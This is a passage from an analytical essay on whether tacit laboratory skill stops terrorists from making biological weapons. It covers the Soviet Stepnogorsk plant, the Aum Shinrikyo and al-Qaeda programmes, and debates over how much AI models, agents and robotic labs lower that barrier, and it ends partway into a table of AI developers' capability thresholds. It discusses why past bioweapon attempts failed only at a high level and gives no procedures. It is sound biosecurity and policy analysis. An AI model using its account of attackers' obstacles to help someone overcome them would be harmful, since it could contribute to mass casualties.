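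She also classifies tacit knowledge by who holds it. *Personal* knowledge belongs to one individual and comes from years of practice. Abi Olvera, in an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, compares biology with plumbing or surgery, where people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing many times under supervision. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives the example of an instruction to handle a sample gently. How gently depends on the sample, and a beginner who ruins it may never find out why.

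*Communal* knowledge is spread across a team, so each member keeps only part of it when the team breaks up. After the Soviet collapse, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not go to work for Iran or North Korea. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought at the time that this was sensible, but she later concluded that at institutes where the important knowledge was communal, the payments had helped preserve it by keeping the teams together.

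*Organisational* knowledge lies in how an institution arranges its work and in the habits its staff share. Alex Spelling, another reviewer of her book, mentions a foam the United States once made for its Trident missile warheads. When the government wanted more in the early 2000s, many of the specialists had retired, and making it again was slow and expensive.

Secret programmes are especially bad at building this kind of knowledge. Their leaders keep staff apart to avoid leaks, so a scientist with a problem may not know that a colleague has already solved it. They also tend to promote people they trust over more competent colleagues. South Africa's programme put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities, and in Iraq, government loyalists replaced more capable scientists.

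On this theory, a lone novice lacks any communal or organisational knowledge, however good the instructions are. The theory is harder to use for prediction, because an analyst can nearly always explain a failure afterwards by missing tacit knowledge but cannot say beforehand how much of it a particular group needs. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley tried to estimate how long people take to lose such skills, and found that it depends too much on their surroundings to give a figure. *Bioweapons proliferation*, an article on Soviet weapons scientists in Kazakhstan, similarly argues that existing ideas about tacit knowledge are not good enough to assess the threat or design policies against it.

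### The Soviet production plant

Her best evidence is a case in which government-backed professionals received the instructions. Scientists at a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon, and the Soviet authorities chose a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to produce it. The plant received about 400 pages of documents and a sample of the agent, but its staff tried for two years to produce the weapon and failed.

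The designers then came to Stepnogorsk and worked alongside the staff. This filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, but the plant needed three more years of experiments and tests, five in all, before it could produce the weapon. The result also differed from the original design. Staff at the production plant for a Soviet smallpox weapon also could not make it until the designers came to help.

The last three years are perhaps more revealing than the first two, because by then the scientists who wrote the protocol were on site and still could not simply repeat their own work. Equipment, supplies, water and staff experience vary between laboratories, and living organisms are sensitive to these differences, so people have to adapt a protocol to each new site. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a researcher from Belgium who spent about a year at a New York laboratory learning a technique taught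 in ordinary biology courses. He eventually succeeded there but could not do it after returning to Belgium, and his colleagues suspected that the water was the cause.

Skill with one organism is also of limited use with another. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union staffed a new institute with leading virologists, who spent about five years learning weapons work even though experienced weapons scientists trained them. American veterans of weapons work, who had started with no experience in it, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that it took them about two decades to feel they understood their agents well enough.

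This is strong evidence that documents were not enough, but five years is how long it took to meet a military standard. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who admired the book, pointed out that an army wants a weapon it can aim and that will not harm its own troops. Someone who only wants to kill people may be satisfied with much less. He noted that an accidental anthrax release from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979, years before the programme had a finished weapon, might have killed tens of thousands in different weather. He also complained that the book never made clear what counts as success.

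Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that she had defined a working weapon in a footnote as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. She regarded Sverdlovsk as an accident with an unfinished product, and she left out the Rajneeshees because they had caused only local contamination. Her definition suits the dispute over capability triggers fairly well, since the companies worry mostly about mass casualties. But Hymans is right that we cannot infer from the Stepnogorsk timetable how long an attacker with less demanding aims would need. We cannot infer it from Sverdlovsk either, because the accident took place inside a state programme with far more money and staff than any terrorist group has had.

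The evidence also comes from few places. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* concludes that a mass-casualty weapon requires more than money, recipes and equipment, but it too relies on evidence from a former Soviet production facility in Kazakhstan. Nearly everyone uses Aum Shinrikyo as the example of a terrorist group.

### Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme

Aum Shinrikyo seems at first to have lacked only skill. By 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties, and offices in three other countries. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Philipp Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls its biological programme the most extensive ever discovered outside a government.

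The sect also plainly intended to carry out biological attacks. In 1990 it ran candidates for the Japanese parliament, spent heavily, and won hardly any votes. Asahara then ordered his followers to acquire a biological weapon. They tried to spread biological agents around Tokyo that year and again in 1993. About a dozen members of the inner circle personally took part in the sect's crimes, including some of these attempts.

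As far as anyone knows, the biological attempts harmed no one. Members who accidentally exposed themselves did not fall ill, including one who nearly drowned after slipping into a tank of the product. In 1993 neighbours complained about a smell from one of the sect's buildings. The police collected samples but did not test them until after the sarin attack on the Tokyo underground two years later.

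Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) that first appeared in 2011. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, led a team that interviewed important former members, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, says nobody seems to have questioned them in detail about the biological programme before. The Japanese authorities had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people. The interviews are therefore valuable, although the members were recalling events from more than fifteen years earlier, and some of what they said remains hard to confirm.

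When the team presented its findings, Danzig said that a person with the right training can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe, but that in biology "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on the event, he added that Seiichi Endo, who ran the sect's biological programme, was a virologist and not a specialist in bacteria.

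The comparison is useful because the two programmes shared a leader, a source of money and a need for secrecy, yet only the chemical one killed anybody. However, Danzig's remark about recipes applied to people with appropriate training, and Endo was working outside his field. The sect could also buy what it needed for its chemical work on the open market. So we cannot tell from the comparison how a trained bacteriologist would have done in Endo's place.

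The sect also had the organisational problems that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes in secret state programmes. Its leaders exaggerated the progress of their favourite projects to please Asahara. The police investigated it half-heartedly, but members still suspended their weapons work, sometimes for long periods, whenever they expected a raid. In her book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the sect lost tacit knowledge when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

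### The dispute over why the sect failed

Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, gives a simpler explanation in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (2018). He writes that the sect failed above all because it never had a strain that could cause disease, and secondarily because it lacked competent staff.

He first made the argument in a 1999 article, *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, using information from the chief toxicologist of the Tokyo region. He examined every claim about the sect's biological work, concluded that each effort had either failed or never existed, and traced how false reports of success had spread from one publication to another. He says two later books by Japanese writers confirmed his argument.

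Leitenberg disagrees with Danzig's team less than this suggests. Bleek, drawing on the team's study, also thinks the most plausible explanation is that the sect never obtained a suitable strain. They differ in what they emphasise. Bleek says the case particularly highlights the importance of tacit knowledge, whereas Leitenberg's first lesson is that an attacker must have a pathogen.

A group may fail to obtain the right strain because it lacks access, skill, or both. Bleek thinks the sect avoided legitimate collections of microbes because it feared that investigators could trace a purchase after an attack. If so, more laboratory practice would not have helped it get the strain. But competent staff would probably have realised that their product was harmless before the sect tried to attack people with it. Leitenberg's two explanations therefore overlap, and nobody can say exactly how much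 each contributed to the failure.

The sources also disagree about how qualified the staff were. Olvera writes that the sect's specialists included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Bleek credits it with "some degree of relevant expertise," and mentions that Endo had trained in veterinary medicine and virology and that the leadership included a medical doctor. Leitenberg says Endo was not a microbiologist, and that a doctor and a metallurgist among the senior members had no responsibility for the biological work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the people involved had essentially no applicable expertise.

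If the sect had experienced microbiologists, its failure would suggest that even good scientific training is not enough. If it had none, the failure shows only that unqualified people did badly at a hard task. That is less surprising, but it is closer to the situation that worries AI companies, in which a novice tries to make a weapon with a model's help.

Bleek calls the sect's failure "over determined," meaning that it had more causes than it needed. If the sect had overcome the obstacle that stopped it, he argues, it would probably have met others. The case is therefore good evidence that biological weapons are hard for terrorists to make, but much weaker evidence that a lack of tacit skill alone would have stopped the sect, because other obstacles could have caused the failure.

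Aum may also have been unusually incompetent. Bleek thinks its bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the work, and that a later group might do better. Danzig compared the danger from such cults to Russian roulette, because most are harmless but an occasional one is not. A commenter on Olvera's essay who said they had worked with DNA also called the sect's incompetence freakish. The commenter thought Olvera had exaggerated the skill required, and that basic coordination and first-year college science were enough for much of what she described. The comment is anonymous and concerns individual tasks, so it does not answer the argument about whole programmes, but it shows that people who do laboratory work disagree about how high the barrier is.

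### Al-Qaeda's attempt

Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, suspected that American officials were exaggerating the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time. There is no evidence that they were doing so, but their warnings seem to have given al-Qaeda the idea of pursuing such weapons. Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that they were simple to make. By underestimating the skill required, officials in the 1990s may therefore have slightly increased terrorists' intent to acquire biological weapons.

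Harmouch (2025) finds that al-Qaeda's writings treated weapons of mass destruction both as weapons it would use and as a way to offset its enemies' greater strength. Dolnik's caution about such statements applies here, but al-Qaeda's leaders also spent money and assigned people to the work.

According to Leitenberg, the man al-Qaeda put in charge of its biological work in Afghanistan had a bachelor's degree and had been a medical technician in the Malaysian army. He was not qualified in microbiology and achieved nothing. The group also paid a Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate to find equipment and a disease-causing strain, but he failed too. Leitenberg attributes al-Qaeda's failure, like Aum's, to the lack of a pathogen and of competent staff. These are the two best-known serious attempts by terrorist groups, and both barriers were present in each.

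Strain and skill also came together in the one case that succeeded, the anthrax letters, if the FBI was right about who sent them. The sender's success is therefore equally consistent with skill or access being the main barrier. Telling which it is would require a group that had a suitable strain but no skill, or a great deal of skill but no strain. The published record contains no clear example of either.

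### The charge against AI assessments

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that assessments of AI repeat the errors she found in earlier assessments of biotechnology. Since the 1980s, she writes, people have said that one new technique after another would let untrained people do what had once required experts. She calls this the "de-skilling" narrative, and it is now applied to AI.

Part of her criticism is that a model may give instructions with serious errors that an untrained user will not be able to spot. Even correct instructions are only explicit knowledge, and the user still has to carry them out and adapt them to local conditions. She told Hear This Idea that Libya had bought centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, through a black-market network. Western governments were alarmed, but inspectors later found the machines still in their crates, because nobody in Libya knew how to use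 them.

Her main objection is that most assessments cover only one early stage, usually whether a new technology could help a small group design an agent. Turning an agent into a weapon takes several more stages, each needing different skills, and a mistake in one can ruin the work of the others. Somebody also has to join the stages together and keep the effort going, often for years. She pointed out in the interview that drug companies face a similar problem, since a molecule that looks promising on a computer can still fail after fifteen years of development.

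Suppose an attack requires four independent stages, and a hypothetical group has a one in ten chance of completing each. Its chance of completing all four is 1 in 10,000. If a model raised the group's chance at the first stage to nine in ten, someone who assessed only that stage would conclude that the barrier had almost disappeared, but the group's overall chance would be only 9 in 10,000.

Supporters of capability triggers could reply that the risk has still grown ninefold, which is a lot if the possible harm is enormous. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably say that the true increase is smaller, because the stages are not independent. People who rely on a model for the first stage are likely to also lack the skills for the later ones.

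Looking at one stage can also make the danger seem too small. If a model doubled the group's chance at every stage, from one in ten to two in ten, the overall chance would rise to 16 in 10,000. This is higher than in the first example, but a test of any single stage would show only modest help. Her argument that analysts should study the whole process is therefore stronger than her suggestion that studying part of it leads them to exaggerate the danger.

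The objection applies to some assessments more than others. Olvera says most of them test textbook knowledge and few measure whether people do better at real laboratory tasks. She names a virology test by the research group SecureBio as an exception because it covers practical knowledge that textbooks leave out. A trigger for novices also does not depend on the design of new agents, since a model could help a novice with well-known ones.

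Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not rule out that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. In the interview she asked for estimates of how much a technology would help and whom, and agreed that even ten per cent would be a lot. She said the answer depends on where the user starts. A terrorist group with no background in biology might never finish learning, whereas a professional biologist would begin much further along, and a former weapons scientist further still. Her objection is therefore less persuasive the more expertise the user has. Kathleen Vogel, who has worked with her on the Soviet programme, likewise accepts that AI could become a concern for weapons development, but judges in *AI and bio threat assessments* that the possibility "remains distant."

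How distant the threat is depends on whether only people can hold tacit knowledge. Olvera expects that laboratory robots and AI systems that watch people work will eventually take over some of it, and even the most sceptical experts she interviewed thought this could happen. In early 2024 the host of Hear This Idea asked Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about a machine that could look at a dish of cells and tell a beginner whether they were healthy. She doubted that anyone could build such knowledge into a machine, and thought the work would always need a human somewhere. We cannot test that prediction against the history of the Soviet and Japanese programmes, because it is about future technology.

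## The reply that AI assistance supplies the missing skill

The staff at the Soviet plant in Stepnogorsk could not make an anthrax weapon from 400 pages of documents and made real progress only after the designers came to work beside them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the case to show how little a document conveys, but supporters of capability triggers can cite it too. The designers presumably helped by looking at what had gone wrong and suggesting what to change, which an AI model, unlike a library, can also do to some extent.

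The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, says that language models can help users troubleshoot and "substitute for previously tacit knowledge acquired with decades of experience." If so, the models address the obstacle that the critics themselves consider decisive, which the mere availability of biological agents in the 1990s did not.

### Finding information, troubleshooting and agentic assistance

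The strength of the reply depends on what kind of help the model gives. The simplest kind is finding information. Early sceptics said a chatbot could tell people nothing that a search engine could not, but Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, told Transformer that there is still a stark difference between typing in a question and getting a complete answer, and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself." He is probably right about the time saved, but faster searching would not have helped the staff at Stepnogorsk much, because they already had the documents.

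Troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed and what to change. A baker whose bread has not risen can reread the recipe or call a more experienced baker, who will ask how warm the kitchen was and base the advice on the answer. Similarly, someone in a laboratory can describe a failed experiment to an AI model, perhaps with a photograph, try what it suggests, and report the result. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that people must adapt every protocol to local conditions, and this kind of exchange is one way to do that.

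Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made this case on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said he knew of doctoral students who saw their professor once a month and now took their problems to a chatbot, which he compared to an "infinitely patient postdoc-level assistant." He also thought AI could have helped earlier terrorist programmes with some of their publicly known mistakes. That is plausible for mistakes a competent colleague would have caught, but the groups may not have asked the right questions. Aum Shinrikyo's members attacked people with a product they apparently didn't realise was harmless.

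Agentic assistance is help from an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, instead of answering single questions. The Transformer reporter who got lost in a protein database had to find the tool, give it the right input and interpret the output. Moulange expects that people will soon put questions like the reporter's to an agent, which will run the specialised programs and explain the results in ordinary language. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that agents can already do some biological design work by themselves.

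Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main objection is that somebody has to join the stages of a project together and keep it going for years. In principle, an AI agent could help with this too, by keeping records, planning the next step, and flagging results that contradict earlier ones. Secret programmes lose knowledge because their leaders keep staff apart, and a shared assistant might restore some of that knowledge.

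In 2026, however, agents were better at planning than at laboratory work. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper from that year, says people confuse giving information with the ability to carry out science. It describes agents as increasingly good at planning long projects and directing robots or software, but still poor at handling materials, reading ambiguous physical signs and troubleshooting when the cause could be almost anything. One scientist interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of why AI is hard to use in physical research, said AI could help him draft a protocol or plan a small piece of an experiment, but could not connect the different stations in his laboratory because that required knowing how the place was laid out.

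### Brent and McKelvey: much of the skill can be put into words

The most direct challenge to the idea of a tacit-knowledge barrier came in December 2025 from RAND, an American research institute. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security by wrongly treating hard-to-explain laboratory skill as a requirement for making a biological weapon.

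Brent and McKelvey argue that "tacit knowledge" is a label for many separate abilities, though they do not deny that scientists know things they find hard to explain. As Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia explains in his essay *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they break tacit knowledge down into smaller capabilities and argue that a model might be able to give guidance in words on each one. On this view, a scientist's seemingly mysterious feel for the work is a long list of things that nobody has bothered to write down together.

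They support this with three kinds of evidence:

- **A man who taught himself.** Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist with no formal scientific training, used information from the internet to make explosives for his 2011 attack.
- **Earlier efforts to write procedures down.** Other people had documented how scientists construct viruses in the laboratory, which Brent and McKelvey take as a sign that text can convey such work.
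- **Conversations with AI models.** They questioned three models released in 2024 about a demanding procedure with a known virus and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

Breivik's notes are more useful to the argument than his success alone because, by Turner's account, they show that following written instructions was not enough. He repeatedly had to choose between alternatives, work around practical constraints and solve unexpected problems. Critics say novices lack these abilities, but he acquired them alone. He is also the kind of isolated, angry person Sprinzak thought would never have the technical ability for mass destruction, although he killed most of his victims that day with guns, not the bomb.

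But he made explosives, which is chemistry. Richard Danzig's contrast between following a recipe and having a feel for growing bacteria therefore counts against using this case as a model for biology. One reason for the difference, according to Olvera, is that a trace of contamination seldom matters in chemistry, whereas a stray organism in a biological culture multiplies and can take it over. A beginner may take weeks to find out why the work failed, or never find out, which makes it hard to learn by trial and error.

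Brent and McKelvey anticipated the objection and assert that what Breivik did was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used in work with animal viruses. If they are right, the move from chemistry to biology strengthens their argument. But complexity is only part of what makes a task hard to learn alone, since a task with many steps and clear signs of failure may be easier to learn than a shorter one whose failures are invisible. Danzig's contrast doesn't settle the matter either, because he was speaking of people with appropriate training who follow a recipe, and Breivik had no such training. His case shows that at least one determined novice went well beyond what Danzig's remark would lead us to expect, but in chemistry, not biology.

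Breivik's case is also a single success. People who taught themselves a dangerous skill are easier to find than those who tried and gave up, because the latter seldom leave a record. And Breivik worked in 2011, without a language model. If the internet was enough for him, his case shows that a novice can overcome a lack of training, but not how much AI would add.

If tacit knowledge was never much of a barrier, lack of skill cannot explain why there have been so few biological attacks. The difficulty of getting a pathogen, police work or the small number of people who want to attack would have to explain more of that scarcity. Rejecting the second objection to capability triggers therefore tends to strengthen the first. A reader can consistently reject both only if AI has recently put into words knowledge that was hard to find written down before, which is a claim about the models rather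 than about tacit knowledge in general.

### Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's answer

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that such arguments rest on too narrow a definition of tacit knowledge, which covers tips that somebody could write down but leaves out unconscious skill and the knowledge that teams and organisations hold.

This dispute is partly about words. If tacit knowledge is defined as what people cannot easily say, then showing that they can say some of it only reclassifies that part as explicit knowledge. The substantive question is how much tacit knowledge remains and whether it is enough to stop a particular person from doing a particular task. Brent and McKelvey's conversations with models cannot answer that question, because they show only whether the instructions were right. Answering it would require testing whether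 somebody without training could carry them out.

Her other point, that an untrained user cannot spot the errors in a model's advice, applies less to experts. They may get real help in diagnosing a problem, but they still have to check the answer in the laboratory.

How much a novice's inability to judge advice protects us depends on how often the models are wrong and whether the novice can tell that an experiment has failed, both of which may change. People often rely on advice they cannot evaluate, from doctors and mechanics for example, and do well if the adviser is good enough, so the objection will weaken if models become more reliable. When an experiment fails quickly and visibly, a novice can report this and ask again without having judged the advice. The objection is strongest when the failure is hidden or appears only after months of further work, because the novice may continue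 with a worthless product.

### Götting: a model can hold what no one person can

Götting reached a similar conclusion in a different way. SecureBio had built a virology troubleshooting test intended to cover hands-on knowledge, and he told Transformer that he and his colleagues were shocked when an OpenAI model outscored most of the specialists who took it. The model had never worked in a laboratory, so he needed to explain how it could have that knowledge.

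He suggested that people may call this knowledge tacit because they are "unable to hold all these disparate pieces of information" in their heads without tying them to years of experience. A virologist who suspects a certain cause for a failed culture may be drawing on hundreds of small facts she could not list, learned from papers, colleagues and earlier failures. A language model can hold many more such facts at once and needs no experience to connect them.

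Brent and McKelvey say that people could put the skill into words if they broke it down. Götting's explanation, by contrast, requires only that the pieces exist somewhere in the model's training data, even if no single person has ever collected them or put the whole skill into words. This also partly answers Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about communal knowledge, since a model could in principle combine what many people have written separately.

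But a model can only combine what somebody recorded. The teams she studied worked in secret on weapons, and much of what they knew was never made public. Ordinary virology has a far larger literature, so Götting's explanation is more convincing for common laboratory problems than for the difficulties of making a weapon. He also offered it as a hypothesis, with a "perhaps," and a high score could have other explanations. For example, written questions may suit a model's abilities better than a virologist's.

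With a written question, someone has also already noticed that something went wrong, decided which details matter, and described them in the right terms. A novice at the bench must do all this before the model can help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial with novices, makes the related point that questions written by experts in technical language may overstate how useful a model is to untrained people.

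Many of the scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* doubted that AI could match this part of their work. They described using sight, touch and even smell to judge a problem on the spot. One had worked at a laboratory that considered using AI to place organoids (small, fragile clusters of tissue) under a microscope, but decided that a person would be quicker and more reliable. The scientist added that they might do some tasks only once, so training a system to do those tasks would not be worthwhile. Working scientists are not neutral judges of whether a machine could replace them, but their examples are specific and concern noticing and handling rather than explaining.

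Moulange thinks the test result refuted the claim that AI could never overcome the tacit-knowledge barrier, but he agreed with his interviewer that a written test cannot easily cover physical skills such as holding a pipette. The remaining dispute is over how much of the barrier is physical. An AI that troubleshoots well would remove most of the barrier if novices mostly fail because they cannot work out what went wrong, but much less of it if they fail because their hands are unsteady or because they don't notice that anything is wrong.

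Teaching could narrow the gap. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with people who had no laboratory experience, raises the possibility that a model could help pass on tacit knowledge by tailoring its explanations to the learner. Olvera notes that AI systems can also comment on live video of someone's technique. Either would make the model more like the visiting designers at Stepnogorsk, who could watch the staff work, although the plant needed three more years even with them there.

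### Robots as a substitute for skilled hands

Much of this argument would not apply to a laboratory that does the physical work itself. If robots handled the samples and an AI system read the results, the user would need neither manual skill nor the training to interpret what happened. Such a laboratory was a distant prospect when Ben Ouagrham-Gormley discussed it in early 2024, but parts of it existed by late 2026.

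OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used a language model and an automated laboratory to improve a method of making proteins without living cells. The model proposed experiments, the laboratory's robots ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that this cut the cost per gram of protein by 40% compared with the best earlier method and raised the yield by 27%. This is a real scientific improvement, but the task suited a machine well because the robots could repeat the same kind of experiment many times and measure success as a number.

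People still had to deal with the model's mistakes. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the model once specified a negative amount of water, and that the technicians who noticed ran the experiments at a slightly larger total volume. On 2 March 2026, Ginkgo opened a service that lets researchers anywhere submit experiments to its robots, from $39 a run. Ginkgo is also set to build a laboratory with 97 robots for the US Department of Energy, due to start work by 2030.

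Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a more ambitious system, a laboratory called AutoDNA, in Nature on 4 November 2026. A user makes a request in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents divides up the work, which includes searching the literature, designing the protocol, operating the instruments and revising the plan. The scientists gave the agents a plain description of what each instrument can do and a standard way to control it, according to the Chinese news report *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (Jiang, 2026). In one demonstration, the system stored digital information in DNA and read it back correctly, which took 11,382 hardware operations.

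Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that this required a lot of human work. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies, dealt with several equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations used only DNA and related molecules, with no cells or animals. He notes that they do not show that a novice could do anything dangerous with such a system, nor do they measure how much it would help a novice.

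Living material is harder for robots. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) describes a "reality gap" between a plan and what happens in a biological experiment. Experiments can fail without visible signs, conditions drift, and samples get contaminated or mixed up. A robot's precision solves none of these problems. Le Cong, a Stanford scientist who co-founded a project that brings AI into laboratories, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that a fully self-driving laboratory was a bad idea and that people should stay in charge. He and his colleagues have also written that AI systems lack tacit knowledge. His project depends on people and AI working together, so he has some reason to favour that arrangement, but he has no obvious reason to understate what AI can do.

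This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's prediction that laboratory work would always need a human somewhere. But that human need not be the person who wants the experiment, which makes the prediction less reassuring. Turner notes that AutoDNA relied on human expertise even when the person making the request supplied none. Automation can therefore reduce the skill the user needs while leaving the total skill in the process almost unchanged, because the people who set up and maintain the facility supply the expertise.

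A would-be attacker would then have to rely on those people or have his own facility. Olvera thinks no legitimate automated laboratory would carry out the most dangerous parts of the work, but she says this assumes proper regulation, which is not yet in place. AutoDNA tests its instrument commands in a simulation before running them, which catches operating mistakes. Turner says recognising a harmful experiment needs a separate check, which he wants laboratories to make before the robots start. Building a private facility would avoid the scrutiny of an outside owner, but Olvera explains that experts have to calibrate an automated system for each new kind of work, so a group without experts would still lack the skills it needed, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

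### Novices and people with training

The reply is much more convincing for people who already have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes three groups of users. Non-experts get easier access to information but still lack experimental skill. Experts in a neighbouring field can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Specialists already have the basic competence, so they mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

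Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objections are weaker for a trained biologist, who can often recognise bad advice, describe a failure accurately and carry out the suggested change. GovAI adds that experts can use agents to test many more designs, and *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* argues that the near-term concern should be groups with enough money to combine agents with automated equipment. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. The reporter concluded that a disgruntled postdoctoral virologist with AI help is more likely to succeed than an untrained person who wants to cause harm.

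Nobody knows how much AI helps trained people. Moulange said he knew of no regular survey of how it helps leading scientists, and his evidence from doctoral students was anecdotal. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who disagrees with Moulange about the danger but wants much the same evidence, would like American scientific institutions to observe researchers who use AI and record what it can and cannot do for them.

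AI help appears to matter most for people with relevant training, which is an awkward fit for capability triggers written for novices. The record of biology graduates suggests that very few want to attack anyone. The larger number of malicious people Amodei worries about are mostly untrained, and for them the reply still depends on models or machines making up for what they cannot see or do in the lab.

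The group between beginners and specialists may deserve more attention than either. Aum Shinrikyo's Seiichi Endo, a virologist trying to work with bacteria, was in this group. An AI adviser with a specialist's knowledge of bacteria might have helped him more than it would help a complete beginner, but he would still have needed a strain that could cause disease.

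## The reply that a trigger is a precaution and not a forecast

Scientists may argue for years about how much laboratory skill an AI model can replace, but a developer with a finished model has to decide much sooner whether to release it and with what protections. Supporters of capability triggers say the developer can do this without settling that argument or knowing how many people want to attack, because a trigger is a conditional promise and not a prediction.

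Holden Karnofsky explained the reasoning at length in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. He had helped develop the idea the year before with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and had since been privately encouraging companies to adopt it. He was therefore an advocate, but he gave reasons for his choices, whereas the companies had published their thresholds with little explanation.

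### Karnofsky's example

Karnofsky calls a capability trigger a "tripwire." His example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he suggests that this person would probably have a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A "substantial chance" might be anything above 10%. He leaves "catastrophically damaging" open, with the COVID-19 pandemic as one point of reference.

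This tripwire covers the whole attempt, so Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's complaint that assessments look at only one early stage does not apply to it as written. The complaint may still apply to the tests that developers use.

If a model has the ability, the developer must provide two protections:

- **Safe release.** The developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice.
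- **Secure storage.** The developer must guard the model's files so well that a terrorist would be very unlikely to obtain them.

Both are necessary because safeguards on the public version don't prevent misuse of a stolen copy. A developer that cannot provide both should not release the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. These requirements don't apply to models that lack the ability.

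Karnofsky thought this could be an attractive compromise. People who believe dangerous models are about to arrive can support the commitment because it should soon produce strong protections, and so can people who believe such models are decades away, who will expect it to require little more than some testing. They only have to agree on what a developer should do if such a model appears.

The compromise works for people who disagree about when the ability will arrive, but less well for those who disagree about whether it would matter. A follower of Sprinzak could accept that a model will one day give excellent advice on poisoning people and still think expensive safeguards unnecessary, because so few people want the advice. Karnofsky did not try to persuade such a reader. He provisionally assumed that the commitment's benefits exceeded its downsides, and said that whether it is wise depends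 on the specifics of the risk.

The bargain also requires tests that can distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. If the tests can't do this, the person who expected to pay only for testing will end up paying for the safeguards too.

### Testing a model and counting attackers

Karnofsky addressed intent in an appendix, where he wrote that only a small percentage of people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and that "the overlap with people who would want to is even smaller." He worried that a capable model would give every determined user an expert adviser, and so multiply the number of people who have both the intent and the ability.

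Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to carry out such an attack and one in a thousand of them has the skill, which leaves one capable attacker. If a model raised that share to one in ten, there would be 100. The developer can influence the share without knowing how many people want to attack, and this is the best reason for writing a trigger in terms of ability alone. But that number still determines how much good the safeguards do. If only ten people wanted to attack, the same model would produce one capable attacker, not 100.

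A developer can learn about the share by testing the model, since it has the model before anyone else and can question it for weeks and give it tools. It cannot learn the number of people who want to start an epidemic this way. Those people hide, and their number may change once a model is available, because some who had dismissed the idea as too difficult might reconsider.

Companies learn something about their users after release. OpenAI looks for signs of misuse, and Google DeepMind reviews incidents. But by then the model is public, and companies cannot tell from a request for dangerous information whether the person would act on it. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* quotes OpenAI as refusing to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing its safeguards.

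Laboratories already take precautions without first forecasting an accident. Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. The comparison is imperfect because accidents can happen without anyone intending harm, but a safeguard against misuse is useful only if somebody wants to misuse the model.

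An AI developer that concentrates on what it can measure could also end up knowing its model well and its potential attackers badly. It would then risk repeating the mistake Zanders saw in the 1990s, when governments defined the threat by their own weaknesses. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can be measured and the harm is plausible, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

### The thresholds in force in December 2026

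METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published safety policies. The three most detailed early policies came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies' current thresholds are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025); and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which dates from April.

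| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help is for |
|---|---|---|
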